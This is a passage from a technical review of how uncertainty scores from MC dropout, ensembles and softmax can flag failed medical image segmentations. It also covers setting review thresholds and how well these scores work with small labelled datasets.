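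The researchers next used what they already knew about borders to aggregate the uncertainty. They masked the border, weighted voxels by their distance from it, or divided by the segmented volume, and combined each of these with a mean, a sum or the logarithm of a sum. A random forest predicted the Dice score from the nine resulting numbers. This improved on the plain average, and the most useful number was the mean that gave more weight to voxels far from the border.

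The best results came from 102 features that a software package extracted from the thresholded uncertainty map. One of the two most important was sphericity, which measures how closely a shape resembles a ball. A solid ball has a sphericity of 1, while a hollow shell with a radius of 20 voxels and a thickness of 2 has about 0.22. A good mask usually leaves a thin shell of uncertainty around the tumour, so higher sphericity suggests the mask may be wrong. The other top feature measured how much runs of similar uncertainty values varied in length.

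With these features, all the uncertainty methods except learned variance performed similarly, including the plain softmax score. The comparison somewhat favours the learned aggregations, because the forests were trained on Dice scores whereas the plain average had no training. Even so, the voxel scores that seemed useless after averaging contained enough information to find failed masks.

### Five datasets and unfamiliar scans

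The BraTS patients came from one challenge, and the test scans resembled the training scans. Zenk and colleagues built a wider test from five public collections of 3D scans, most with test cases that differed from the training cases in a known way:

| Dataset | Training cases | Test cases | Difference in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 235 | 100 | Larger share of low-grade tumours |
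| Heart, MRI | 190 | 450 | 390 images from three other scanner makers |
| Prostate, MRI | 26 | 92 | 86 cases from other institutions |
| Covid-19 lung lesions, CT | 160 | 109 | 70 cases from other institutions |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 367 | 122 | None introduced |

For each dataset, they trained 25 U-Nets, five for each of five splits of the training data. The ensembles had five members, and MC dropout used ten forward passes, or five for the kidney scans. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), with 1 − Dice as the risk, so lower is better. "Entropy" is the predictive entropy of each pixel, which for a single network is the entropy of its softmax output.

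| Method | Brain | Heart | Prostate | Covid-19 | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, mean entropy | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.273 | 0.365 | 0.161 |
| Single network, entropy without the border | 0.156 | 0.129 | 0.269 | 0.350 | 0.148 |
| Single network, worst patch | 0.164 | 0.143 | 0.277 | 0.384 | 0.140 |
| Single network, forest on simple features | 0.123 | 0.131 | 0.388 | 0.272 | 0.115 |
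| Single network, second network predicts Dice | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.098 |
| MC dropout, mean entropy | 0.201 | 0.147 | 0.266 | 0.363 | 0.158 |
| MC dropout, pairwise Dice | 0.113 | 0.128 | 0.248 | 0.251 | 0.089 |
| Ensemble, mean entropy | 0.166 | 0.138 | 0.234 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.084 |

The ensemble with pairwise Dice was best on every dataset. On the Covid-19 scans, its AURC was 0.125 lower than that of a single network with mean entropy. The Dice score of its accepted masks was therefore 0.125 higher, averaged over all acceptance thresholds.

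That comparison changes the network and the aggregation at once. The ensemble with mean entropy lies between the two and lets us split the improvement:

| Reduction in AURC | Brain | Heart | Prostate | Covid-19 | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a single network to an ensemble, with mean entropy | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| From mean entropy to pairwise Dice, with the ensemble | 0.061 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.091 | 0.059 |
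| Total | 0.096 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.125 | 0.077 |

On average, the aggregation accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement. The exception is the prostate scans, where almost all of the improvement comes from the ensemble.

The contrast between mean entropy and pairwise Dice is sharper for MC dropout. With mean entropy, its AURC was at most 0.007 lower than that of the ordinary softmax pass, and the two did not differ on the brain tumours. With pairwise Dice, its AURC was 0.020 to 0.114 lower than softmax's and close to the ensemble's. The extra passes were therefore useful for producing masks to compare, but averaging them into an entropy map helped very little.

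AURC also improves when the masks are more accurate, so Zenk and colleagues also report the rank correlation between confidence and risk, for which −1 is perfect. On the kidney scans, the correlation for mean entropy was about zero with both a single network and the ensemble. The ensemble's gain of 0.018 on these scans probably came from its more accurate masks. For pairwise Dice, the correlation between confidence and risk was −0.75 when using the ensemble and −0.77 when using MC dropout.

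Results for the other aggregations depended more on the dataset. Leaving out the border helped a single network on all five datasets, but only slightly on the prostate scans. The forest on simple features used five numbers: the average confidence in the lesion, the background and the border, the size of the lesion, and the number of separate pieces in the mask. It matched or beat a forest with many automatically extracted features in most comparisons, so the complexity of Jungo and colleagues' best method may be unnecessary. On the prostate scans, both forests did much worse than the plain average, perhaps because they had so few training cases.

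Detecting unfamiliar scans is a different task from finding bad masks. One method, which measured how far a scan's internal features lay from those of the training scans, was the best at recognising unfamiliar scans on most datasets. It was not among the best at finding bad masks, since a scan from a new hospital may still be easy to segment.

When Zenk and colleagues measured risk by the distance between outlines instead of by Dice, the ranking changed little. This suggests that pairwise Dice did not do well merely because the risk was also based on Dice. They note that earlier studies by Hoebel and colleagues, one of them on similar brain tumours, had found MC dropout better than ensembles for pairwise Dice. The order of the two is therefore less certain than their advantage over mean entropy.

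The best way to combine pixel scores may also depend on the kind of image. Kahl and colleagues' results on lung nodules changed with how they combined the scores. In Smith and Ferrie's tests on street scenes, combining the scores over the whole image seemed best overall, and no single uncertainty measure outperformed all the others. A street scene usually contains many objects, so the total length of the borders may vary less between street scenes than between scans of small and large tumours.

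### When the networks agree on a mistake

Pairwise Dice can miss an error that the sampled masks share. In one kidney scan, the five networks all marked masses outside the kidneys as part of the target, so the error would have gone unnoticed. In a Covid-19 scan, the masks disagreed, but the pairwise Dice was far from the true Dice, perhaps because the annotators at that hospital had drawn lesions differently. The score can still rank scans in such cases, but a pairwise Dice of 0.9 doesn't mean the mask's true Dice is 0.9.

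Programs in a more varied ensemble might share fewer errors. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026) combined existing programs that differ in method and training data to outline the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. From five programs, they selected two neural networks and one program that matches a scan to labelled examples. Together, these three were about as accurate as all five and produced 82% less carbon dioxide when run.

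They tested the combination on 59 patients with dementia, epilepsy or normal cognition, scoring the left and right hippocampus separately. Each score covered only the area that at least one program had marked, plus a one-voxel margin. A mask counted as a failure if its Dice coefficient was below 0.82.

Predictive entropy caught 91.7% of the failures, and 44.2% of its warnings were correct. Variance and mutual information, which measure only disagreement, caught 83%, and about 35% of their warnings were correct. Entropy's advantage is uncertain because the test contained few failures. About 83 hippocampi remained after the researchers set some aside to choose the thresholds, and probably fewer than 15 of those had failed. One more missed failure would therefore lower the share caught by roughly seven points.

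### One score for each organ

A whole-body scan can contain dozens of organs and bones, and the liver mask can still be usable when a rib mask is wrong, so *IMPACT-Seg* scores each structure separately. The study used 247 CT and 253 MRI scans that were not in any of its networks' training data. The networks had two designs. One labelled each slice from five neighbouring slices, and the other worked on 3D blocks. Each design had five networks trained on different parts of the data.

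The main score was the share of the five networks that did not vote for the winning label. If three networks label a voxel as liver and two as stomach, the disagreement is 0.4. The software averaged this over the predicted structure. The table gives the AUROC for finding structures with a Dice below 0.7:

| Score | CT, slices | CT, 3D | MRI, slices | MRI, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement inside the structure | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
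| Disagreement in the border | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Softmax entropy inside the structure | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Softmax entropy in the border | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicted volume alone | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Both scores worked better inside the structure than along its border, as expected from the argument against plain averaging. Treating small structures as risky, shown in the last row as a check, found failures better than softmax entropy did in three of the four columns. But size does not explain why disagreement worked well, because among structures of similar volume disagreement still had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.95, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for volume alone.

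The comparison uses five networks to measure disagreement but only one to measure entropy. It doesn't include entropy from the averaged ensemble or pairwise Dice, so we can't separate the effect of the uncertainty's source from the effect of the aggregation method, whereas we can with Zenk and colleagues' results.

All these figures exclude the structures that the network missed entirely (75 with the slice-based design and 88 with the 3D design). These make up only 2–3% of all failures, but no review threshold would catch them, because they have no predicted region to score. Software could detect a missing liver by comparing the mask with a list of expected organs, but this would not work for tumours, because nobody knows in advance how many a patient has.

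An image-level score can help detect a missed lesion only if some of the sampled masks include it. If every mask is empty, the pairwise Dice is 0/0. Many programs set this to 1, which would give the scan full confidence.

### Choosing a threshold and paying for it

Paul and colleagues object that scores and rankings do not show how much a reviewer should see or what share of the errors will stay unseen. Using a score to select what to review requires a rule, usually a threshold chosen on images with reference masks and tested on others.

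We can set the review rule by choosing what share of structures people will check. Reviewing the most uncertain 20% of structures in the *IMPACT-Seg* scans would catch 75% of the failures with the slice-based design and 81% with the 3D one. If these percentages cover CT and MRI together, about 69% of the reviewed structures were failures with the slice-based design and 52% with the 3D one, while around 6% and 3% of the unreviewed structures had failed. This rule reduces the workload less if we count scans instead of structures. Each CT scan had about 72 scored structures, so a reviewer would check an average of 14 per scan and might still open nearly every scan.

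One can also start from a quality target. Zenk and colleagues give the example of requiring an average Dice above 0.9 among accepted masks. One sorts the validation images by confidence, accepts them from the most confident down, and stops before the average risk exceeds the target. With their four images, whose risks are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, a target of 0.3 allows the first two. One of these accepted masks has a Dice of only 0.5, so a clinic that must avoid bad individual masks also needs to limit how many of them are accepted.

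Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). They used 30% of the hippocampi to set it and the other 70% to test it. For every 100 masks, the resulting rule sends about 35 to a reviewer, of which 15 have failed and 20 are false alarms. The recall implies that one or two failures remain among the 65 accepted masks. Without review there would be about 16, so checking about a third of the masks catches most of the failures. Whether that saves time depends on how long it takes to check and correct a flagged mask compared with drawing one by hand.

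Another common rule is to choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With 15 failures among 100 masks, catching one more failure raises the index by 1/15, and one more false alarm lowers it by 1/85. Maximising the index therefore means accepting up to 5.7 false alarms for each extra failure caught. With one failure among 100 masks, it would mean accepting up to 99. *IMPACT-Seg* also reports results at the threshold that maximises the index on the test scans. These results describe those scans but are likely to be optimistic for new ones.

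If checking a mask takes two minutes and missing a failure is as bad as losing an hour of work, review is worthwhile whenever the probability of failure is above 2/60, or about 3%. This rule requires a reliable estimate of that probability. The failure rate among validation masks with similar scores can provide one.

The number of false alarms per detected failure depends on the failure rate, even if the score works equally well. Suppose a better network fails on 5% of hippocampi instead of 16%, and the warnings still catch 91.7% of failures and flag the same share of good masks as before. The reviewer would receive about 27 masks per 100, and fewer than five of them would be failures. A hospital that improves its segmentation network therefore has to reset the threshold or accept many more false alarms for each failure it finds.

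Thresholds may not transfer between hospitals. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset, and their epilepsy group had eight patients, so they had about five hippocampi for choosing its threshold.

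## What happens when few labelled images are available

The skin-lesion comparisons used 2,000 labelled images for training, and the brain-tumour comparison used 100 patients. A hospital that wants to segment a rare disease may have only a few dozen labelled cases. Its network will make more mistakes, so warnings about possible errors are more useful, but the scores used to produce those warnings may also get worse.

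### Two opposite predictions

Kendall and Gal expect epistemic uncertainty to matter most in safety-critical uses and on small datasets. With fewer training images, more sets of weights fit the data, so dropout passes should disagree more about new images. In one of their experiments, on predicting distance from the camera, the average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78 as the training set grew from 100 to 400 images, while the learned noise variance stayed near 0.5.

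The opposite prediction is that the uncertainty estimates get worse along with the masks, because the same poorly trained network produces both. A network that has seen too few images to learn where a lesion ends may also not have learned where the edge is unclear. The softmax score could also become less reliable, since a network can easily memorise a small training set and then keep pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

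Average uncertainty doesn't show whether uncertainty is higher at the pixels the network gets wrong. If training on fewer images raised the uncertainty of every pixel by the same amount, the average would correctly show that the network had learned less, but the AUROC for finding errors would not change. Kendall and Gal's experiments with smaller training sets measured only average uncertainty and accuracy. They support the first prediction, about how much uncertainty there is, but don't test how well it identifies errors.

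### Fewer brain-tumour patients

Jungo and colleagues trained their brain-tumour network on different numbers of patients and measured its expected calibration error (ECE), which was high with few patients and fell as they added more. They call this troublesome because large medical datasets are rare and good uncertainty estimates matter most when a network is trained on little data.

In this experiment, the researchers tested only MC dropout with a low dropout rate of 0.05, which they chose because it performed about as well as most of the other methods. The results therefore can't show whether softmax or an ensemble would have degraded more or less than MC dropout. The researchers also trained without data augmentation, which people with few images would normally use.

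ECE tends to rise when a network makes more mistakes. A network with 99% confidence at every voxel has an ECE of 1% if 2% of its labels are wrong, and 4% if 5% are wrong. A higher ECE after training on fewer patients is therefore only weak evidence that the scores became worse at finding errors. *Confidence is Not Reliability* cites this result alongside the detection of failed segmentations, which the training-size experiment did not test.

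### The epistemic uncertainty hole

More direct evidence on ranking comes from small photographs. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and computed mutual information, which measures disagreement among the networks, on the test images. With more than about 1,000 training images, mutual information fell as the training set grew, and it was clearly higher for misclassified photographs than for correctly classified ones. With fewer, it rose as the training set grew, and its distributions for the two groups nearly coincided. Mutual information was therefore least useful for detecting errors when training images were scarce, which is when it should help most according to the Bayesian argument.

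They then also varied the size of the network, using simpler networks with two hidden layers. Epistemic uncertainty dropped in large networks trained on few photographs, both with ensembles and with MC dropout, and this drop is the "hole". Uncertainty should have been highest there, since large networks trained on little data can fit it in the most ways. These networks also tended to be less uncertain about photographs of house numbers than about the kinds of photograph they had trained on, so the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images fell below 0.5. On handwritten digits, an easier task, uncertainty fell with more data, as expected.

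Fellaji and Pennerath don't settle on a cause. Ten poorly trained networks may all give each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1. Their predictions would then match, so mutual information would be near zero while predictive entropy was high. The hole would then be a weakness of disagreement scores, not of total uncertainty. This remains a guess, because the study doesn't report how well predictive entropy or a single softmax score separated the errors.

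The figure of 1,000 images cannot be assumed to apply to skin lesions. A CIFAR-10 photograph has a single label, chosen from ten classes, whereas a lesion image at the 224 × 224 resolution that DeVries and Taylor used has 50,176 labels, one for each pixel, chosen from two classes. A hundred lesion images therefore contain about five million labelled pixels. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that these are equivalent to far fewer independent examples, but nobody knows how many. A hole for lesion segmentation might begin at a different number of images, or might not exist.

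### Chest radiographs

In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of training set sizes. They trained ten classifiers on subsets of between about 138 and 137,593 chest radiographs, each to detect eight findings, such as fluid around a lung. As Kendall and Gal would predict, the average uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation across 30 dropout passes, was higher with less training data, throughout training and for every finding.

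Classifiers with less data also made fewer updates to their weights. Each trained for 150 passes through its own subset in batches of 48 images, which meant about 450 updates for the smallest subset and about 430,000 for the largest. Some of the extra uncertainty may therefore come from shorter training. The standard deviation also changed during each run. It fell for the first 20 to 30 passes, then rose along with the loss on new images as the classifier began to overfit. A warning threshold chosen early in training may not suit the same network later.

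Hauke and colleagues tested whether MC dropout improves detection of one trained classifier's errors beyond the confidence from an ordinary forward pass. Confidence alone detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74. A logistic regression combining confidence with the dropout standard deviation reached 0.77 (95% interval for the gain 0.014 to 0.033). The comparison with this softmax-type baseline is fair and favours using both scores, but they did not repeat it for each training size, so it does not show whether the gain would be larger with 138 radiographs.

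Hauke and colleagues' small training sets were easier to work with than a small set of lesion images would be, because their classifier started from a network that had already learned general image features from a large collection, and because they had 34,860 labelled validation images whatever the size of the training set. They also scored findings for the whole image, so their study has no equivalent of the uncertain border around a lesion.

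### Segmentation from a few examples

Some newer networks can segment a new organ without retraining. The user supplies a few example images with their masks, and the network uses them to segment a new image. This is called in-context segmentation. Gehad, Zerefa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, gave such a network 1 to 32 examples and trained a second network to predict whether the resulting mask would be poor, defined as having a Jaccard index below the dataset's median.

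Failures were easier to predict with more examples on three of the four datasets: heart ultrasound, white blood cells, and the femur on hip X-rays. The AUROC rose most for the femur, from 0.60 with one example to 0.92 with 32. For the pelvis, on the same X-rays, the AUROC stayed near chance and fell when there were many examples.

This seems to support the second prediction, but the kind of failure probably changed too. With 16 examples, the median Jaccard for the femur was above 0.95 and the failure threshold was still 0.92, so most masks were good. The remaining failures may have come from unusual X-rays that are easy to recognise. With only one example, a mask can fail because the software happened to pick a poor one.

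The study also differs from the skin-lesion comparisons in its method. The second network uses general features of the new image and the examples, not the predicted mask or any uncertainty map. It needs many labelled images of its own: for heart ultrasound, it trained on 375, each paired with 240 sets of examples.

A clinic with very few masks may gain more from choosing its examples well. With a single example, using the image most similar to the new one instead of a random one raised the median Jaccard by 0.16 on heart ultrasound and 0.14 on white blood cells.

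### Sixteen photographs of the retina

Maganti's study of retinal vessels is closer to a small hospital's situation. The DRIVE dataset has 20 training photographs and 20 test photographs. Maganti trained the network on 16 of the training photographs and used the other four for validation. Part of the U-Net was pretrained on everyday photographs. A single dropout layer near the output, with a rate of 0.3, supplied the randomness for Monte Carlo dropout.

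Maganti tried three rules for choosing which pixels a person should review. The first applies one uncertainty threshold to all images. The second flags the same percentage of pixels in every image. The third multiplies the uncertainty by the margin score, as described earlier. The paper reports how far each rule lowers the error rate among the pixels left unflagged, from which one can work out the share of all errors that the flags catch:

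| Uncertainty | Rule | Pixels flagged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | One threshold for all images | 33% | 51% |
| MC dropout | Same percentage of every image | 25% | 57% |
| MC dropout | Weighted by closeness to 0.5 | 11% | 54% |
| Test-time augmentation | One threshold for all images | 13% | 61% |
| Test-time augmentation | Same percentage of every image | 25% | 85% |
| Test-time augmentation | Weighted by closeness to 0.5 | 12% | 60% |

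Every rule did better than chance, since flagging 25% of the pixels at random would catch 25% of the errors. Under every rule, test-time augmentation with six flipped or rotated copies did better than MC dropout with 30 passes. The weighting that helped MC dropout so much hardly changed the results for test-time augmentation, probably because Maganti measured disagreement by variance for the augmented copies and by mutual information for the dropout passes. Variance can only be high when the average probability is well away from 0 and 1, so it already contains some of what the weighting adds. The comparison between the two methods therefore changes both the source of the predictions and the formula for disagreement.

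The paper reports two AUROCs for MC dropout, 0.722 and 0.838, both from 30 passes. The Dice scores also differ, at 0.763 and 0.791, which is much more than the change of about 0.002 from increasing the number of passes from 5 to 30. The paper doesn't explain these differences, but the most likely reason is that the two sets of results come from different trained networks.

Differences of that size are plausible with so few images. When Maganti repeated the training on five different splits of the 20 training photographs, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. Its standard deviation was 0.057, compared with 0.004 for Dice, so two networks can produce equally good masks and still differ greatly in how well their uncertainty identifies errors. Test-time augmentation beat MC dropout on all five splits, so its advantage is more certain than the size of that advantage, which is 0.16 or 0.04 depending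 on which dropout figure one uses. Maganti's significance test (p < 0.001) compares the methods across test images, not across repeated training runs.

Maganti used the same four validation photographs to pick the best version of the network during training, set the review thresholds and choose the constant for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling then raised the ECE on the test images from 3.5% to 4.3% for MC dropout and from 3.5% to 3.9% for test-time augmentation. Maganti attributes this to the ECE already being low. Another possible reason is that a temperature that fits four eyes can suit the next 20 poorly.

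These results don't show how well softmax finds errors after training on 16 images, because Maganti left softmax entropy out of the comparison. The paper does report that the ECE fell from 24.5% with a single pass to 3.5% with dropout passes, and it attributes the higher figure to overconfidence. That explanation is hard to accept, because overconfidence can't push the ECE above the error rate. With a Dice of 0.736 and vessels covering at most 15% of the image, the network mislabelled no more than about 11% of pixels. Either the single pass was badly underconfident or something else went wrong in the calculation, so the fall in ECE is a weaker argument for sampling on small datasets than it looks.

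### Setting a threshold with ten failures

A score that needs no extra labels still needs them once someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose a hospital has ten validation images on which the segmentation failed, and its threshold catches nine of them. The observed rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 100%. The lower limit is the true rate p at which catching nine or more of ten failures would happen only 2.5% of the time:

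p¹⁰ + 10p⁹(1 − p) = 0.025, which gives p = 0.555.

| Failures caught | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

These intervals assume that the hospital fixed the threshold in advance. If it instead looks at the ten scores and picks the highest threshold that still catches nine failures, the threshold equals the second-lowest score. A new failure of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the 11 gaps around the ten scores, and the threshold catches it in the nine gaps above the second-lowest score. The expected detection rate is therefore 9/11, or 82%, even if new images resemble the validation set.

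Finding ten failures can require labelling many images. The winning entry in the 2017 skin-lesion challenge failed on 15% to 26% of images, so about 40 to 65 labelled validation images would contain ten failures. At a failure rate of 5%, it would take about 200 images. A network trained on very few images will fail more often, so finding ten failures would take fewer labelled images.

A hospital can avoid this step by reviewing a fixed share of its images, such as the most uncertain 20%. Choosing that share requires no reference masks, but without some labelled failures, the hospital cannot estimate how many poor masks it accepts.

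Checking whether an existing score still works needs labels too. Maganti suggests measuring the AUROC on a small labelled sample at each new site, and flagging whole images instead of pixels if the AUROC falls below about 0.70. On familiar photographs, with four held out each time, it came as low as 0.71. If a handful of images at a new hospital gave 0.68, it would be hard to tell a real drop from sampling variation.

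### Teaching a second network to recognise bad masks

A quality predictor needs bad masks to train on, but a segmentation network produces few of them on its own training images. DeVries and Taylor trained both of their networks on the same 2,000 skin images, so the quality predictor was trained on few bad masks and rarely predicted a Jaccard index below 0.2 on the test images. They judged the ISIC dataset too small to set aside separate labelled images for the quality predictor, though these would probably have yielded more bad masks.

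If 2,000 images are too few to split, the problem is much worse with 100. Holding back 25 images would yield only four to seven failures at the 2017 winner's failure rate, and the segmentation network would lose a quarter of its training data. Zenk and colleagues' random forest on simple features did worse than plain averaging only on the prostate scans, which had 26 training cases, and a similar shortage may explain this.

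Cross-validation makes better use of the labels. The hospital trains five segmentation networks, leaving out a different fifth of the images each time, and uses each network to segment the fifth it has not seen. All 100 images then have a realistic mask for the quality predictor to learn from, including perhaps 15 to 26 failures. This requires four extra training runs, but the five networks can also serve as an ensemble. Fifteen failures are still very few for a network that must learn from whole images what a bad mask looks like.

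### Filtering pseudo-labels

Hospitals with few masks often have many scans that nobody has labelled. In self-training, a network learns from the labelled scans, segments the unlabelled ones and then trains again on both, treating its own predictions as labels. These pseudo-labels contain errors, and training on them can make the errors permanent. Researchers can use uncertainty scores to leave doubtful pixels out of the training.

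In the worked example from the start, 400 of the 10,000 pixels are wrong. Removing the 500 flagged pixels takes out 200 of these errors and lowers the share of wrong labels from 4% to 2.1%. The remaining 200 are the errors the network was most confident about, and the next round of training teaches the network to repeat them. Most of the removed pixels lie along borders, so the network also trains on fewer pixels from the areas where it makes most of its mistakes.

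The simplest filter keeps a pixel if its softmax probability is above a threshold. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Self-training with dual uncertainty for semi-supervised medical image segmentation*, find this efficient but object that one threshold can't suit every pixel. They save several versions of the network during its initial training and compare the masks these versions produce. They start with the half of the unlabelled images whose masks changed least and add the other half later. Within each image, they use the disagreement between two output branches to adjust how much each pseudo-label counts, which takes only one pass through the network.

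Filtering does not always help when labels are scarcest. *Harmonizing Generalization and Specialization* (Lu, Hong and Yang, 2025) compared methods on CT scans of the pancreas, with 62 training scans of which only some had labels. The mean teacher, a basic method, trains a network to match the predictions of a second network, whose weights are a running average of the first network's weights. UA-MT adds an uncertainty filter to this design. With six labelled scans, the average Dice was 64.3% without the filter and 62.0% with it. With 12, the filter raised the average Jaccard from 60.6% to 62.5%.

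That reversal would make sense if uncertainty became unreliable on very small training sets, but it may be chance, because the standard deviations were 8 to 12 points and the test set had 20 scans. On brain MRI with 29 labelled subjects, the filter again made little difference. The average Dice was 83.2% with it and 84.0% without it.

Lu and colleagues' own method takes pseudo-labels from two networks. One is a running average like the one above, and the other is a large model already trained on many kinds of medical scan. The method ignores a pixel if the entropies of both predictions are above a threshold. If only one entropy is below the threshold, it uses that prediction. If both are below it, it averages the two predictions, giving more weight to the one with lower entropy. The threshold rises from 0.75 to 1 during training. If the entropy is in bits and there are two classes, the method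 at first ignores pixels where both networks give probabilities between 0.21 and 0.79, and by the end it ignores none.

With six labelled pancreas scans, this method reached a Dice of 80.4%, close to the 81.9% of an ordinary network trained on all 62. Another method, BCP, reached 80.7%. Both methods paste patches of labelled scans into unlabelled ones, so this mixing may explain more of the improvement than filtering by entropy does.

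### The comparison nobody seems to have made

Searches found no study that compares how well softmax, MC dropout and a combined estimate find errors at several training-set sizes. *Uncertainty Quantification using Variational Inference for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Sagar, 2020) reports that Dice on brain tumours rose from 53% to 64% as the training size went from 5 to 20, and gives the average uncertainty of MC dropout and ensembles. It doesn't report whether that uncertainty found errors at any of the sizes.

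Camarasa and colleagues trained on sets of eight sizes, the smallest with three carotid scans, but they pooled all the sizes when counting which score won and did not include single-pass softmax. In Zenk and colleagues' benchmark, with mean entropy as the score, MC dropout and the ensemble both improved on softmax most for the prostate, the dataset with the fewest training cases, though the gain from MC dropout was tiny. This is the best hint that sampling helps more when data are scarce. But the prostate scans also differ from the others in organ, scanner and hospital, and the improvement could come from better masks.

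A direct test would be to train the same network on, for example, 25, 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 skin images and score the same 600 test images each time. Each size would need several training runs. If the AUROC varied between runs as much as it did on Maganti's retinal photographs, the average of five runs would have a standard error of about 0.025, eight times the gap DeVries and Taylor measured between softmax and MC dropout with 2,000 images. Computing every score on the same trained networks would remove much of this noise from the comparison, because a good or bad run would affect all the scores together.
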